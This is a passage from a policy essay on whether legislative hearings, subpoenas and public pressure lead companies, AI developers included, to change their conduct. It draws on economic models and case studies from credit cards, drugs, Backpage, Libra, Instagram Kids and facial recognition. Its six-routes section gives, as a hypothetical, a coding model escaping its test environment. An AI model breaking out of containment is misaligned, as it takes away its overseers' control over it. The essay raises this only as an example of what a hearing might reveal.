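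Even these penalties do not guarantee that a founder based abroad will appear. In December 2025 a committee summoned Bom Kim, the American founder of the online retailer Coupang, over a leak of data from more than 33 million customer accounts. Kim did not attend, Coupang sent its interim chief executive, Harold Rogers, and the committee moved to file a criminal complaint. Coupang does most of its business in South Korea, so an AI developer with only a sales office in Seoul would have less at stake.

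Unlike British MPs, the New York City Council can go to court to enforce a subpoena. Section 29 of the city charter allows the council and its committees to investigate the city's affairs, demand documents and take testimony under oath. If a witness ignores a subpoena, the council can seek an order from the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. A witness who then disobeys the judge is in contempt of court. When the council called five AI companies to a hearing in October 2026, it subpoenaed only SpaceXAI, which had not answered its requests, according to Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento*.

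The council's weak point is its remit, because a developer could object that a decision to release a model worldwide is not a city matter. The council would do better to ask about risks to New York's residents, infrastructure and services, or about bills within its own powers. State subpoenas also generally reach only people found in New York, so a company with an office there is easier to compel than a chief executive in California.

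### Google and OpenAI decline an invitation

In February 2025, Google and OpenAI turned down invitations to a joint session of two British House of Commons committees on AI and copyright because a government consultation on the subject was still open. Chi Onwurah, one of the two chairs, said, "We chose not to press them" (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

The consultation was a weak excuse, since it did not prevent anyone from speaking to MPs. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, gave evidence that day, although Onwurah thought it was probably still preparing its own response to the consultation. The committees did not issue a summons, so they never found out whether one would have worked.

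In March, after the consultation had closed, Onwurah sent both companies four written questions and asked for answers by 2 April, according to Screen Daily. One question was whether they would publish their consultation responses, which the committee wanted to see either way. Google's answer, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Google, in relation to the AI and Copyright consultation* (2025), is dated 2 April. Tech Monitor reported that both companies' submissions opposed the government's plan to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out.

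The letters gave MPs the companies' positions in writing, which was much of what they wanted, but no chance to challenge the companies in person. A House of Lords committee did question Google the following January. Google's representative said the company did not believe it needed a licence to train its models on other people's work, according to Press Gazette.

### Why companies come anyway

A refusal often attracts more attention than a dull hearing would. Jones and Ludlam, who write for lawyers with corporate clients, advise cooperation mainly for this reason. The retail bosses Sir Philip Green and Mike Ashley both resisted select committees at first, then gave in under pressure. Executives may also worry about their standing, particularly in industries where a regulator decides who is a "fit and proper person" to run a company.

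Hearings can be useful to the company, too. Jones and Ludlam describe one where an MP asked life sciences executives what the committee should press ministers on, ten minutes before the ministers were due to appear. An AI developer that wants a say in a future testing law has a similar reason to attend.

But attending can go badly. In January 2025 Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, told the fast-fashion company Shein that its witness's evasiveness "bordered on contempt". A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with no good answers not to attend. Byrne also chaired the committee that invited four AI companies to a hearing in October 2026.

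Zuckerberg's choices in 2018 suggest that other factors mattered more than a legislature's formal power to summon him. He testified to Congress in April, and in May he went to Brussels to meet the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups, who had no power to summon him. He refused to go to London, where MPs claimed to have that power. The EU was a far larger market than Britain alone, and its new data protection law took effect three days after the Brussels meeting. The format in Brussels also suited him, because the members asked all their questions before he answered any, which let him choose what to address.

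A company can also limit scrutiny by choosing who testifies. Facebook sent policy staff to London and Ottawa, and OpenAI sent its regional head of policy to Byrne's hearing. Such witnesses can explain the company's position and promise to pass questions on, but they may not have been present when the company decided to release a model. A committee that cannot question the people who were present has to rely on what the company has told its representative.

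## Why would a company change a decision that no law forbids?

If a developer delays a model or tightens a filter after a hearing, although no committee can order it to, its managers have probably concluded that refusing would harm the company more. Legislators can increase that harm by threatening a law, alarming customers and investors, creating evidence for lawsuits, worrying business partners, or strengthening employees who already opposed the decision.

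### Six routes from a hearing to a decision

A regulatory threat is how likely the company thinks it is to face a costly law or rule unless it changes its conduct. This route depends on legislators more than the other five do, because a newspaper can also embarrass a company, but it takes legislators to pass a law.

A company may lose customers who learn something at a hearing that it had not told them. A bank that hears how a coding model escaped from its test environment, for example, might buy from a competitor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes similar pressure through recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice, he writes, and customers and the media sometimes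 have the same effect. Amodei has a stake in this account and does not name the companies or the practices.

Investors are harder to predict. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which had gone public eleven days earlier, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that the index provider MSCI added the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The price rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, though they did not punish it.

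Testimony can also be used against a company in court. If an executive tells Congress that the company knew about a weakness before launch, people harmed by it can quote the answer in an American lawsuit. Even a hearing that reveals nothing new puts the company on notice, so it can no longer claim ignorance if it fails to fix the weakness. Courts' use of testimony is much more limited in Britain, where parliamentary privilege generally prevents them from using a witness's evidence to a select committee against that witness.

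Most developers also depend on other businesses, such as cloud providers, app stores and insurers. Even a partner that does not believe the critics may ask the developer for assurances or a change in the product if it fears being summoned itself. It can act faster than a legislature because it can renegotiate its contract with the developer.

Finally, a company's employees rarely all agree on a disputed release. Those who lost the argument can use a hearing to reopen it, particularly if an executive has made a public promise that they can quote in the next meeting. But they have to be free to speak. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Weeks earlier, the news site Vox had reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a restrictive agreement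 and risking their shares. That report led to a change without any action by a legislature. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed embarrassment and said the company had removed the term from its exit papers, according to the Persian-language Tabnak's *نامه افشاگرانه کارمندان شرکتهای هوش مصنوعی*.

### What a concession is worth

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the standard economic account of regulatory threat, using pollution as its subject. In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers who want stricter rules then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies can prevent this by cutting pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost to consumers. The voluntary cut can be smaller than what a law would have required,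 and consumers may still be better off because they avoid the cost of organising and lobbying.

The easier it is for campaigners to organise, the more companies must concede. A hearing makes organising easier because committee staff gather evidence at public expense and press coverage reaches voters whom campaigners would otherwise have to reach themselves.

A simpler version, with probabilities, describes the choice for a single company. Let L be what the law would cost it, p₁ the chance of the law if it does nothing, p₂ the chance if it makes a concession, and C the cost of the concession. The company gains by conceding when

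C < (p₁ − p₂) × L

Suppose a law would cost a developer $500 million and has a 5% chance of passing, so the developer's expected loss is $25 million. If a hearing goes badly and the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss rises to $100 million. If a concession would then lower the chance to 8%, and the expected loss to $40 million, the developer benefits from making it as long as it costs less than $60 million.

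The same concession might have been worth making before the hearing. If it would have cut the chance of a law from 5% to 2% then, it was worth $15 million to the developer. The developer would have had reason to make a $10 million concession without any hearing, and would refuse an $80 million one even after the hearing. The hearing changes the decision only if the concession costs between $15 million and $60 million. Cheap concessions are therefore poor evidence of legislators' influence, even when they come the day after a hearing.

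Now suppose that these percentages describe only the chance that Congress passes the bill, and that there is an 80% chance the President then vetoes it and Congress fails to get the two-thirds vote in both chambers needed to override. Each probability of the bill becoming law is then a fifth of the original percentage.

| | No veto expected | 80% chance of a successful veto |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law before the hearing | 5% | 1% |
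| After the hearing | 20% | 4% |
| After a concession | 8% | 1.6% |
| Most the company would pay to concede | $60 million | $12 million |

The hearing was just as damaging, but the company now has reason to offer only a small fix. Committees facing a hostile president have to rely more on customers, courts and the other routes. However, a president cannot veto state bills, and a developer that plans several years ahead will also consider who might be president next.

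This calculation leaves out some practical problems. Managers have to guess the probabilities, and optimistic ones will concede too little. A concession can also backfire if it shows that a safeguard is feasible and inexpensive, because the company loses its best argument against making the safeguard compulsory. If the concession lowered the chance of a law only from 20% to 18%, it would be worth $10 million. Once the bill fails, the company no longer has this reason to keep the concession. A developer can quietly loosen a filter that drives away customers every month, but California's law makes it harder to drop a rule in a published safety framework. Economists have tested the theory mainly in other industries.

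### Why a delay costs more than a fix

Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026). If a company of that size delayed a model by a month and lost 5% of that month's revenue, the delay would cost it about $270 million, more than four times what the concession in the example was worth. A new filter or a warning label might cost a few million dollars and lose few customers.

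The delay might still be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Suppose the same law would cost each of five developers $500 million, and one of them can reduce the law's probability from 20% to 8% by holding back a model. Each developer saves an expected $60 million, for a total of $300 million, which is more than the $270 million the delay costs. But the developer that waits pays that whole cost, while the other four share the benefit and probably gain some of its customers. Each developer would therefore prefer that another one wait, which economists call a free-rider problem.

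One company's restraint would probably reduce the threat by less than this, because legislators would still worry about the other four. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and officials in which modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced demand for stricter laws, most strongly when every company in the industry joined.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic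 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy keeps some stricter commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same measures.

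OpenAI has made a similar case. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves each signatory free to break it.

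Still, companies sometimes hold back on their own. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that the company had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead by doing so. The six-week training delay in November was also unilateral. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work done in the meantime, and that Anthropic's products came out on schedule. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it probably did postpone something.

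A company that shows restraint evidently gets some of the benefit itself. If Amodei is right about recruits and customers, free riders do not share in that part. It is probably large enough to justify many small fixes and an occasional delay, but it would have to be much larger to justify keeping a finished model off the market while competitors sold equivalents.

### One mistaken developer is enough

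A harmful release can happen even if every developer cares only about the public good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to society, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if the most optimistic member mistakenly judges it beneficial. This resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

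If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five developers, each with an illustrative 10% chance of releasing a harmful model by mistake, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Bostrom and colleagues instead derive p from the size of members' errors in estimating the action's value. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of those errors, each member has about a 16% chance of misjudging it, and in a group of four the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

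A committee protects the public more by questioning all five developers than by questioning one at length, though questioning one may produce a better hearing. If the committee persuades one developer never to release such a model, the risk falls from 41% to 34%. If it makes all five somewhat more careful, so that each has a 5% chance of error, the risk falls to 23%.

Developers' mistakes are probably not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read each other's papers and use some of the same outside evaluators. If all five relied on one flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of at least one harmful release would be 10%. The real figure probably lies between 10% and 41%. But when a shared test fails, all five make a harmful release, so the average number of harmful releases is the same as with independent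 mistakes. Shared errors therefore reduce the danger mainly for open-weight models, where the first release does most of the damage and nobody can reverse it. Competition could also raise the 10% figure, since a developer that expects a rival to launch next week has less time to check its judgement.

The paper suggests several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding, and a well-run hearing might help them do so. Each could also demand a wider margin of safety. In one version of the model, four members should each go ahead only if their estimate is more than one standard deviation of the error above zero. Developers could also defer to a vote, an existing law or a temporary agreement. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. National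 law would leave the same problem between countries, because a developer in the most permissive one could still go ahead.

Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that conformity can help groups that are already powerful, such as cartels. Five developers that meet to agree on holding back a dangerous model could use the same meetings to keep out newcomers. In one respect, a legislature is a better place to settle the question, because it represents people who have no model to release but whom the decision will affect.

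### Companies that want the law

The regulatory-threat model applies only if the law would hurt the company, but some companies say they want such a law. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported the California, New York and Illinois acts. He also called for binding technical tests of frontier models, similar to those for airliners. The November essay goes further, calling for limits on the pace of development.

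Critics suspect commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic urged an industry-wide slowdown in June, days after reportedly filing to go public. A strict testing law could benefit a company that already has a large safety staff, because smaller rivals would have to hire one. If such a law cost a developer $100 million but won it $150 million of business from rivals that struggled to comply, the developer would gain $50 million. A hearing that raised the law's chances of passing by 15 percentage points would then be worth $7.5 million to it.

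A less cynical explanation is that a developer that wants to be careful but cannot afford to do so alone would benefit from a law that binds its competitors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a related case, in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both can make the product safer and both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its share. A weak standard for the adapting company alone can make the product less safe, because the original developer can cut its own safety work, often profitably, and leave the rest to its customer. Legislators should therefore expect developers to object less to rules for their customers than to rules for themselves.

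Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, and either one weakens the threat. A committee that wants a concession from such a company would do better to threaten a law the company dislikes, perhaps one that makes it pay for harm its models cause. The company may also make voluntary changes to help bring about a law. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards the framework he asks legislators to adopt, so the measures are poor evidence that the company feared legislation.

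## Has political pressure changed company conduct in other industries?

Companies in several industries have held down prices, paid more tax or dropped products while politicians were threatening or criticising them. Showing that the politicians caused these changes is harder, because legislators usually hold a hearing in response to a scandal, and the scandal alone may be enough to make the company change.

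In October 2012 Reuters reported that Starbucks had paid no UK corporation tax for three years. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned the company's finance chief on 12 November, customers called for a boycott, and activists planned protests in its cafés for 8 December. On 6 December Starbucks promised to pay about £10 million a year for two years, whether or not it owed the money. Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2014), in *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior*, attribute the change to reputational damage. The reporters, the committee and the customers all contributed to that damage.

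### How to divide the credit

Four tests help to separate the influence of legislators from other causes:

1. Order of events: did the company change after the legislators acted? If it changed before their first letter, they probably were not the cause. A change just before a hearing is different, because the company knows the date in advance.
2. Competing causes: who else wanted the same change at the time, and could they have hurt the company more?
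3. Comparison: did similar companies that legislators left alone change too? If so, the cause probably lay elsewhere, unless those companies expected to be next.
4. Duration: did the change survive once attention had moved on? The answer says little about who caused the change, but a lot about what it was worth.

Companies' own explanations are a poor substitute for these tests, because a company that gives in to legislators may not want to admit it, and a company fighting officials in court has reason to exaggerate their influence.

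### Credit cards and drugs under the threat of price controls

In November 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he would like credit card rates to come down. One business day later the US Senate voted 74–19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest card issuers were charging 19.8%. The cap never became law, and by late April 1992 the trade press considered the threat of a cap small.

Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, compared the 20 largest issuers, which politicians had singled out, with smaller ones in a sample of nearly 200. In 1992 the large issuers cut their interest rates by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more than the small ones, or by 1.0 to 1.3 points more after adjusting for customers who defaulted. Three of the four estimates were statistically significant. But the comparison cannot separate the Senate's influence from that of AT&T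 and other new competitors, which had entered the market at about the same time and competed mainly with the large issuers. Better credit scoring was also letting issuers offer lower rates to safer customers.

Share prices give better evidence of the threat. The large issuers' shares fell by 10.6% in the eleven trading days after Bush's remark, compared with 3.9% for the market. When one of them then announced a rate cut, its shares rose about 11% more over the next five days than the market's movements would predict, and its rivals' shares rose 4% to 5% more. Similar announcements at other times had almost no effect on the shares of the issuer or its rivals. A lower risk of regulation can explain why one bank's rate cut would make its rivals more valuable, which competition cannot easily explain. The main weakness is that the comparison includes only three announcements made during the threat.

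The rivals were free riding on the concession, but the bank that made it gained more than they did, so investors apparently saw some benefit to the bank itself in going first.

Average card rates were about two points lower three years later, long after the Senate had lost interest. Stango suggests that the threat of a cap never quite disappeared. In February 1993, shares in three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11% in a day on a rumour that President Clinton was reconsidering a cap, then recovered when the White House denied it. Competition from AT&T could also have kept rates down, even without pressure from Congress.

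Drug companies faced a longer threat during Clinton's attempt to reform American health care. In the spring of 1993, leaks suggested that the White House task force favoured price controls. Many companies pledged to keep price increases at or below inflation. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the pledge as a joint agreement, which antitrust law would otherwise forbid. The department refused on 1 October.

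Many companies appear to have coordinated anyway. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) examined the list prices of 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of 162 price changes were increases of almost exactly 4.2%. No other six-month period between 1989 and 1996 had such a dense cluster. The 4.2% figure matched the previous year's rise in drug producers' prices, which the association's president had cited in a speech in March 1993.

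Companies that sold more drugs for older people had more to fear, because the government could control the prices of those drugs through Medicare, its insurance programme for the elderly. These companies were somewhat more likely to choose 4.2%, although the statistical evidence is weak. Companies with longer-lasting patents also had more to lose, but they were no more likely to choose 4.2%.

The companies conceded less than their list prices suggested. Wholesale buyers negotiate discounts from those prices, and the coordination was much weaker in separate data on what buyers actually paid for antibiotics. Ellison and Wolfram think the companies may have been mostly interested in "window dressing". Still, they found little evidence that the most affected companies raised prices faster afterwards to catch up, even though Congress had shelved the reform by September 1994. Legislators who question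 AI developers face a similar problem, because they can see a published safety policy more easily than the safeguards in the product.

### Oil prices and tax under the threat of publicity

Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, used television coverage of the energy crisis to measure political pressure on oil companies in 1979. They compared the major American companies' prices with those of less visible competitors. Heavier coverage affected the majors' relative prices for home heating oil, which households buy, but not for residual fuel oil, which went to customers such as electric utilities. The majors seem to have held down prices where voters would notice.

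Television coverage could also have influenced companies by embarrassing them. A related study, *Regulation via Threats* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1990), helps to distinguish this effect from fear of regulation. Large oil companies held down diesel prices when coverage of the industry was extensive, but less so when the government was busy with other issues. Embarrassment shouldn't depend on how busy the government is, so this pattern suggests the companies were worried about regulation. They also showed less restraint when unrest in the Middle East gave them another explanation for high prices.

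Ellison and Wolfram point out that, in this research, high oil prices may themselves have caused the television coverage. The health reform is less open to this objection, since it rose and fell for many reasons unrelated to the price of any one drug.

Dyreng and colleagues studied a campaign by the charity ActionAid. In 2010 ActionAid found that about half the companies in the FTSE 100, the largest on the London Stock Exchange, had not published the full lists of subsidiaries that a 2006 law required. The lists would show which companies had subsidiaries in tax havens. ActionAid threatened the companies with bad publicity and asked Companies House, the official register, to enforce the law. Nearly all the companies complied within two years.

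The researchers compared the companies that had broken the rule with those that had already published their lists, using data on 72 companies from 1997 to 2012. In the 2014 draft, the rule-breakers' tax rates rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to the others. The two groups had not diverged in 2008 or 2009, and the difference persisted through 2012. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) reports that the increase was about 2.7 points in the version published in 2016. For a company with the median pre-tax profit of £618 million, that would mean about £17 million more tax a year.

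This study has a better comparison group than the others, but it provides the least evidence about legislators. ActionAid started the campaign, a minister ordered an investigation, and Companies House had a law to enforce. MPs' main contribution was a pair of early day motions in 2011, which let members record an opinion and rarely lead to a debate.

The credit card and drug studies measure the effect of threatened legislation, while the oil and tax studies measure the effect of publicity, combined in the tax case with official enforcement. None of them isolates the effect of a hearing or a committee's letter. They also deal with prices and tax payments, which a company can adjust by a few per cent, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model often has fewer intermediate options.

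Soffe and Incerti found that scrutiny of some companies can reduce the pressure on others. In 2021 the European Union agreed to make about 6,000 multinationals publish their taxes country by country from 2026. The researchers compared large listed European companies with those too small for the rule to cover. They found no overall change in tax rates by 2023, but rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points in energy, utilities and real estate, mainly at companies with reason to worry about their reputations. Banks were exempt because an older, looser rule already applied to them. Large banks' tax rates fell by more than 7 percentage points as campaigners turned to other industries. If AI companies behave similarly, a committee that concentrates on one developer may make the others less careful.

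### Backpage closes its adult section

The Senate's investigation of Backpage, a classified advertising site, was closer to a release decision because it concerned a whole section of the site. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that people were using Backpage's adult section to sell trafficked women and children. On 1 October 2015 it subpoenaed records of how the company screened advertisements, how many it blocked and how much revenue the adult section brought in, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Report 114-214*.

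Carl Ferrer, Backpage's chief executive, refused to comply fully with a Senate subpoena. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) observed that most companies would have settled because they cannot bear the publicity of a contempt case. Backpage was evidently less worried about its reputation. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to hold it in civil contempt, the first such vote in two decades, according to AP's *Senate votes to hold website in contempt over sex ads*. On 5 August a federal judge ordered Ferrer to produce the documents. He appealed four days later but handed over some of them while the appeal was pending.

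On 9 January 2017, fifteen months after the subpoena, the subcommittee published a 53-page report accusing Backpage of knowingly facilitating trafficking and of concealing evidence by editing advertisements. Engadget's *Backpage shuts down adult section* (2017) reported that the company's screening removed words such as "lolita" and "little girl", which made advertisements involving minors harder for the police to spot. Backpage closed the adult section within hours of the report's publication. *Backpage.com shutters 'adult' ads section* (Porter, 2017) reported that the company's executives appeared before the subcommittee the next day and refused to testify, citing their right against self-incrimination.

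The timing strongly suggests that the report or the hearing determined the date of the closure. The subpoena also mattered, because the report drew on internal records that outsiders could not have obtained. But other officials had been pressing Backpage for years. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff persuaded Visa and Mastercard to stop handling its payments, and an appeals court later ruled that the sheriff had violated Backpage's right to free speech. California prosecutors charged Ferrer and the site's founders with pimping-related offences in October 2016. A judge dismissed the charges in December, and prosecutors filed new ones two weeks later.

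Backpage said officials had made its adult section "too costly to continue", according to Newser's *Backpage Shuts Adult Section After Damning Report* (2017). This explanation suited the company, which was accusing the government of censorship, but it is still plausible given the loss of card payments and the risk of prison.

Closing Backpage's adult section had less effect than it seemed to, because many of the advertisements moved to the site's dating pages. Similarly, when Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from state attorneys general, much of the trade moved to Backpage. The Justice Department shut down Backpage entirely in April 2018. Days later, President Trump signed a law that made it easier to prosecute and sue websites that facilitate sex trafficking. Senator Rob Portman, who had led the investigation with Claire McCaskill, had sponsored the Senate version.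 The law was probably the investigation's most lasting result, and it also affected websites that the subcommittee had never questioned.

The court case had much less lasting effect. The subcommittee finished its work before the appeals court ruled and no longer wanted the remaining documents, so the court found the dispute moot (Tatel, 2017). The court also vacated the lower court's rulings, and the Senate did not object. According to Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017), this erased a decision that might have made it harder for companies to claim legal privilege before Congress. An AI developer that refused a similar demand could raise many of the same objections.

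### Libra loses its partners and then its bank

On 18 June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a basket of ordinary currencies. Facebook planned to launch it in 2020 with partners that included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. The same day, Maxine Waters, the chair of the House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to stop work on the project. In July, committees in both chambers questioned David Marcus, who ran the project, and he promised that Facebook would not offer Libra until it had satisfied regulators. In October, Mark Zuckerberg told the House committee that Facebook would not take part in a launch anywhere in the world without approval from US regulators.

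Senators put more direct pressure on Facebook's partners. On 8 October 2019, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown wrote to Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe, warning that if the companies joined Libra, they could expect closer regulatory scrutiny of all their payment business. All three withdrew on 11 October.

The senators' letter probably hastened a retreat that had already begun. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported at the start of the month that Visa and Mastercard were reconsidering, and PayPal withdrew on 4 October, before the senators wrote. eBay and Mercado Pago, which had not received the letter, left on the same day as the three companies that had. The senators' threat was credible because payment companies depend on financial regulators for the rest of their business.

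Most of the remaining pressure came from regulators. Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 2019 that Libra could not go ahead until Facebook dealt with concerns about privacy, money laundering and financial stability. The French and German governments also opposed it. In April 2020 the project gave up its plan to rely on a single global coin and proposed separate coins tied to individual currencies. It later changed its name to Diem, withdrew its application for a Swiss licence and arranged to issue a dollar coin through Silvergate, a California bank.

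No regulator formally banned Diem, the digital currency backed by Facebook. But Silvergate, the bank that planned to issue it, needed its supervisors' goodwill, and the Federal Reserve would not give the assurance the project wanted. In January 2022, Diem sold its assets to Silvergate for about $200 million. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead. David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, later called the outcome a political killing and blamed Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen.

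Libra's abandonment counts as a correction because no one ordered Facebook to stop, but the company had little real choice. AI developers do not need a bank to launch a model, so legislators copying the senators' approach would have to write to cloud providers or large customers instead.

### Instagram Kids stops three days before a hearing

In March 2021, BuzzFeed News revealed that Facebook was building a version of Instagram for children under 13. Four Democratic members of Congress wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in April with questions and objections. In May, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon the plan. The attorneys general had more power than the members of Congress because they could sue the company under consumer protection laws. Facebook kept working on the product.

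In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its research on how its products affected children's mental health. The company replied but did not provide its internal studies. On 14 September, the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked findings from those studies, including one that Instagram made body image worse for some teenage girls. The senators announced an investigation that day. On 27 September, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, paused work on Instagram Kids, three days before a Senate subcommittee was due to question Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety.

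The leak was probably the main cause of the pause, since months of letters had failed and the pause came within two weeks of the leak. The hearing gave Facebook a deadline, because pausing the product beforehand would let the company tell senators that it was listening. The two causes were also connected through Frances Haugen, the former employee who had copied the documents. She gave them to both Congress and the newspaper, and testified in October.

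Pausing an unreleased product was also easy, because no users or advertisers depended on it. Facebook kept running Messenger Kids, a messaging service it had launched for the same age group in 2017, although senators and child welfare groups had criticised it too. The difference suggests that legislators should ask about a product before its launch.

Mosseri still defended the idea of Instagram Kids. When senators asked him in December to promise to drop it permanently, he said only that children would need a parent's consent. In September 2024 the company, by then called Meta, introduced more restricted accounts for teenagers, but it still had not launched a version for younger children. Dozens of states were suing Meta over harm to young users by that time, so it had new reasons for caution that had little to do with the 2021 hearing.

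### Facial recognition companies respond to researchers and protesters

Public criticism can improve a product without help from legislators. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

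| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved within months, and the two that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. This is one of the few direct comparisons of its kind in AI, but without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether they were improving too. The named companies also knew which test they would probably face again, so they may have improved more on the test's photographs than in ordinary use.

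Companies took longer to stop selling facial recognition to the police. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's program, Rekognition, had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photographs. Members wrote to Amazon, and the House Oversight Committee held three hearings on facial recognition between May 2019 and January 2020, but Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police.

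Three technology companies announced limits on facial recognition after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests spread across the country. On 8 June, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell to American police departments until a national law governed the technology.

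The order of events suggests that the protests stopped the sales, since two years of letters and hearings had not. However, Democrats had introduced a police reform bill on 8 June that would have restricted facial recognition, so the companies also faced a new threat of legislation. The earlier hearings and audits may also have helped by making facial recognition an obvious thing to give up.

Federal regulators had little to do with it, because the technology didn't need their approval. The government's main contribution came in December 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many of them produced false matches far more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The results made it harder for companies to dismiss the problem as a fault in one academic test. San Francisco and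 several other cities had also banned their own police from using facial recognition.

The moratoria covered only part of the market. Clearview AI, whose business was built on searching billions of photographs from the internet, kept selling to the police. It had less to lose by continuing than Amazon or Microsoft did, because it had no large consumer business to protect and depended heavily on police customers.

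The companies kept their promises to different degrees. Congress did not pass a facial recognition law during Amazon's one-year moratorium, and in May 2021 the company extended it indefinitely. In 2024 Microsoft added a ban on facial recognition by American police to the terms of one of its AI services. IBM had given up only "general purpose" facial recognition, which left it freer to sell other kinds. In 2023 it won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that included face matching for the police, and said this was consistent with its promise.

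## What have legislators' inquiries changed in chatbots and image generators?

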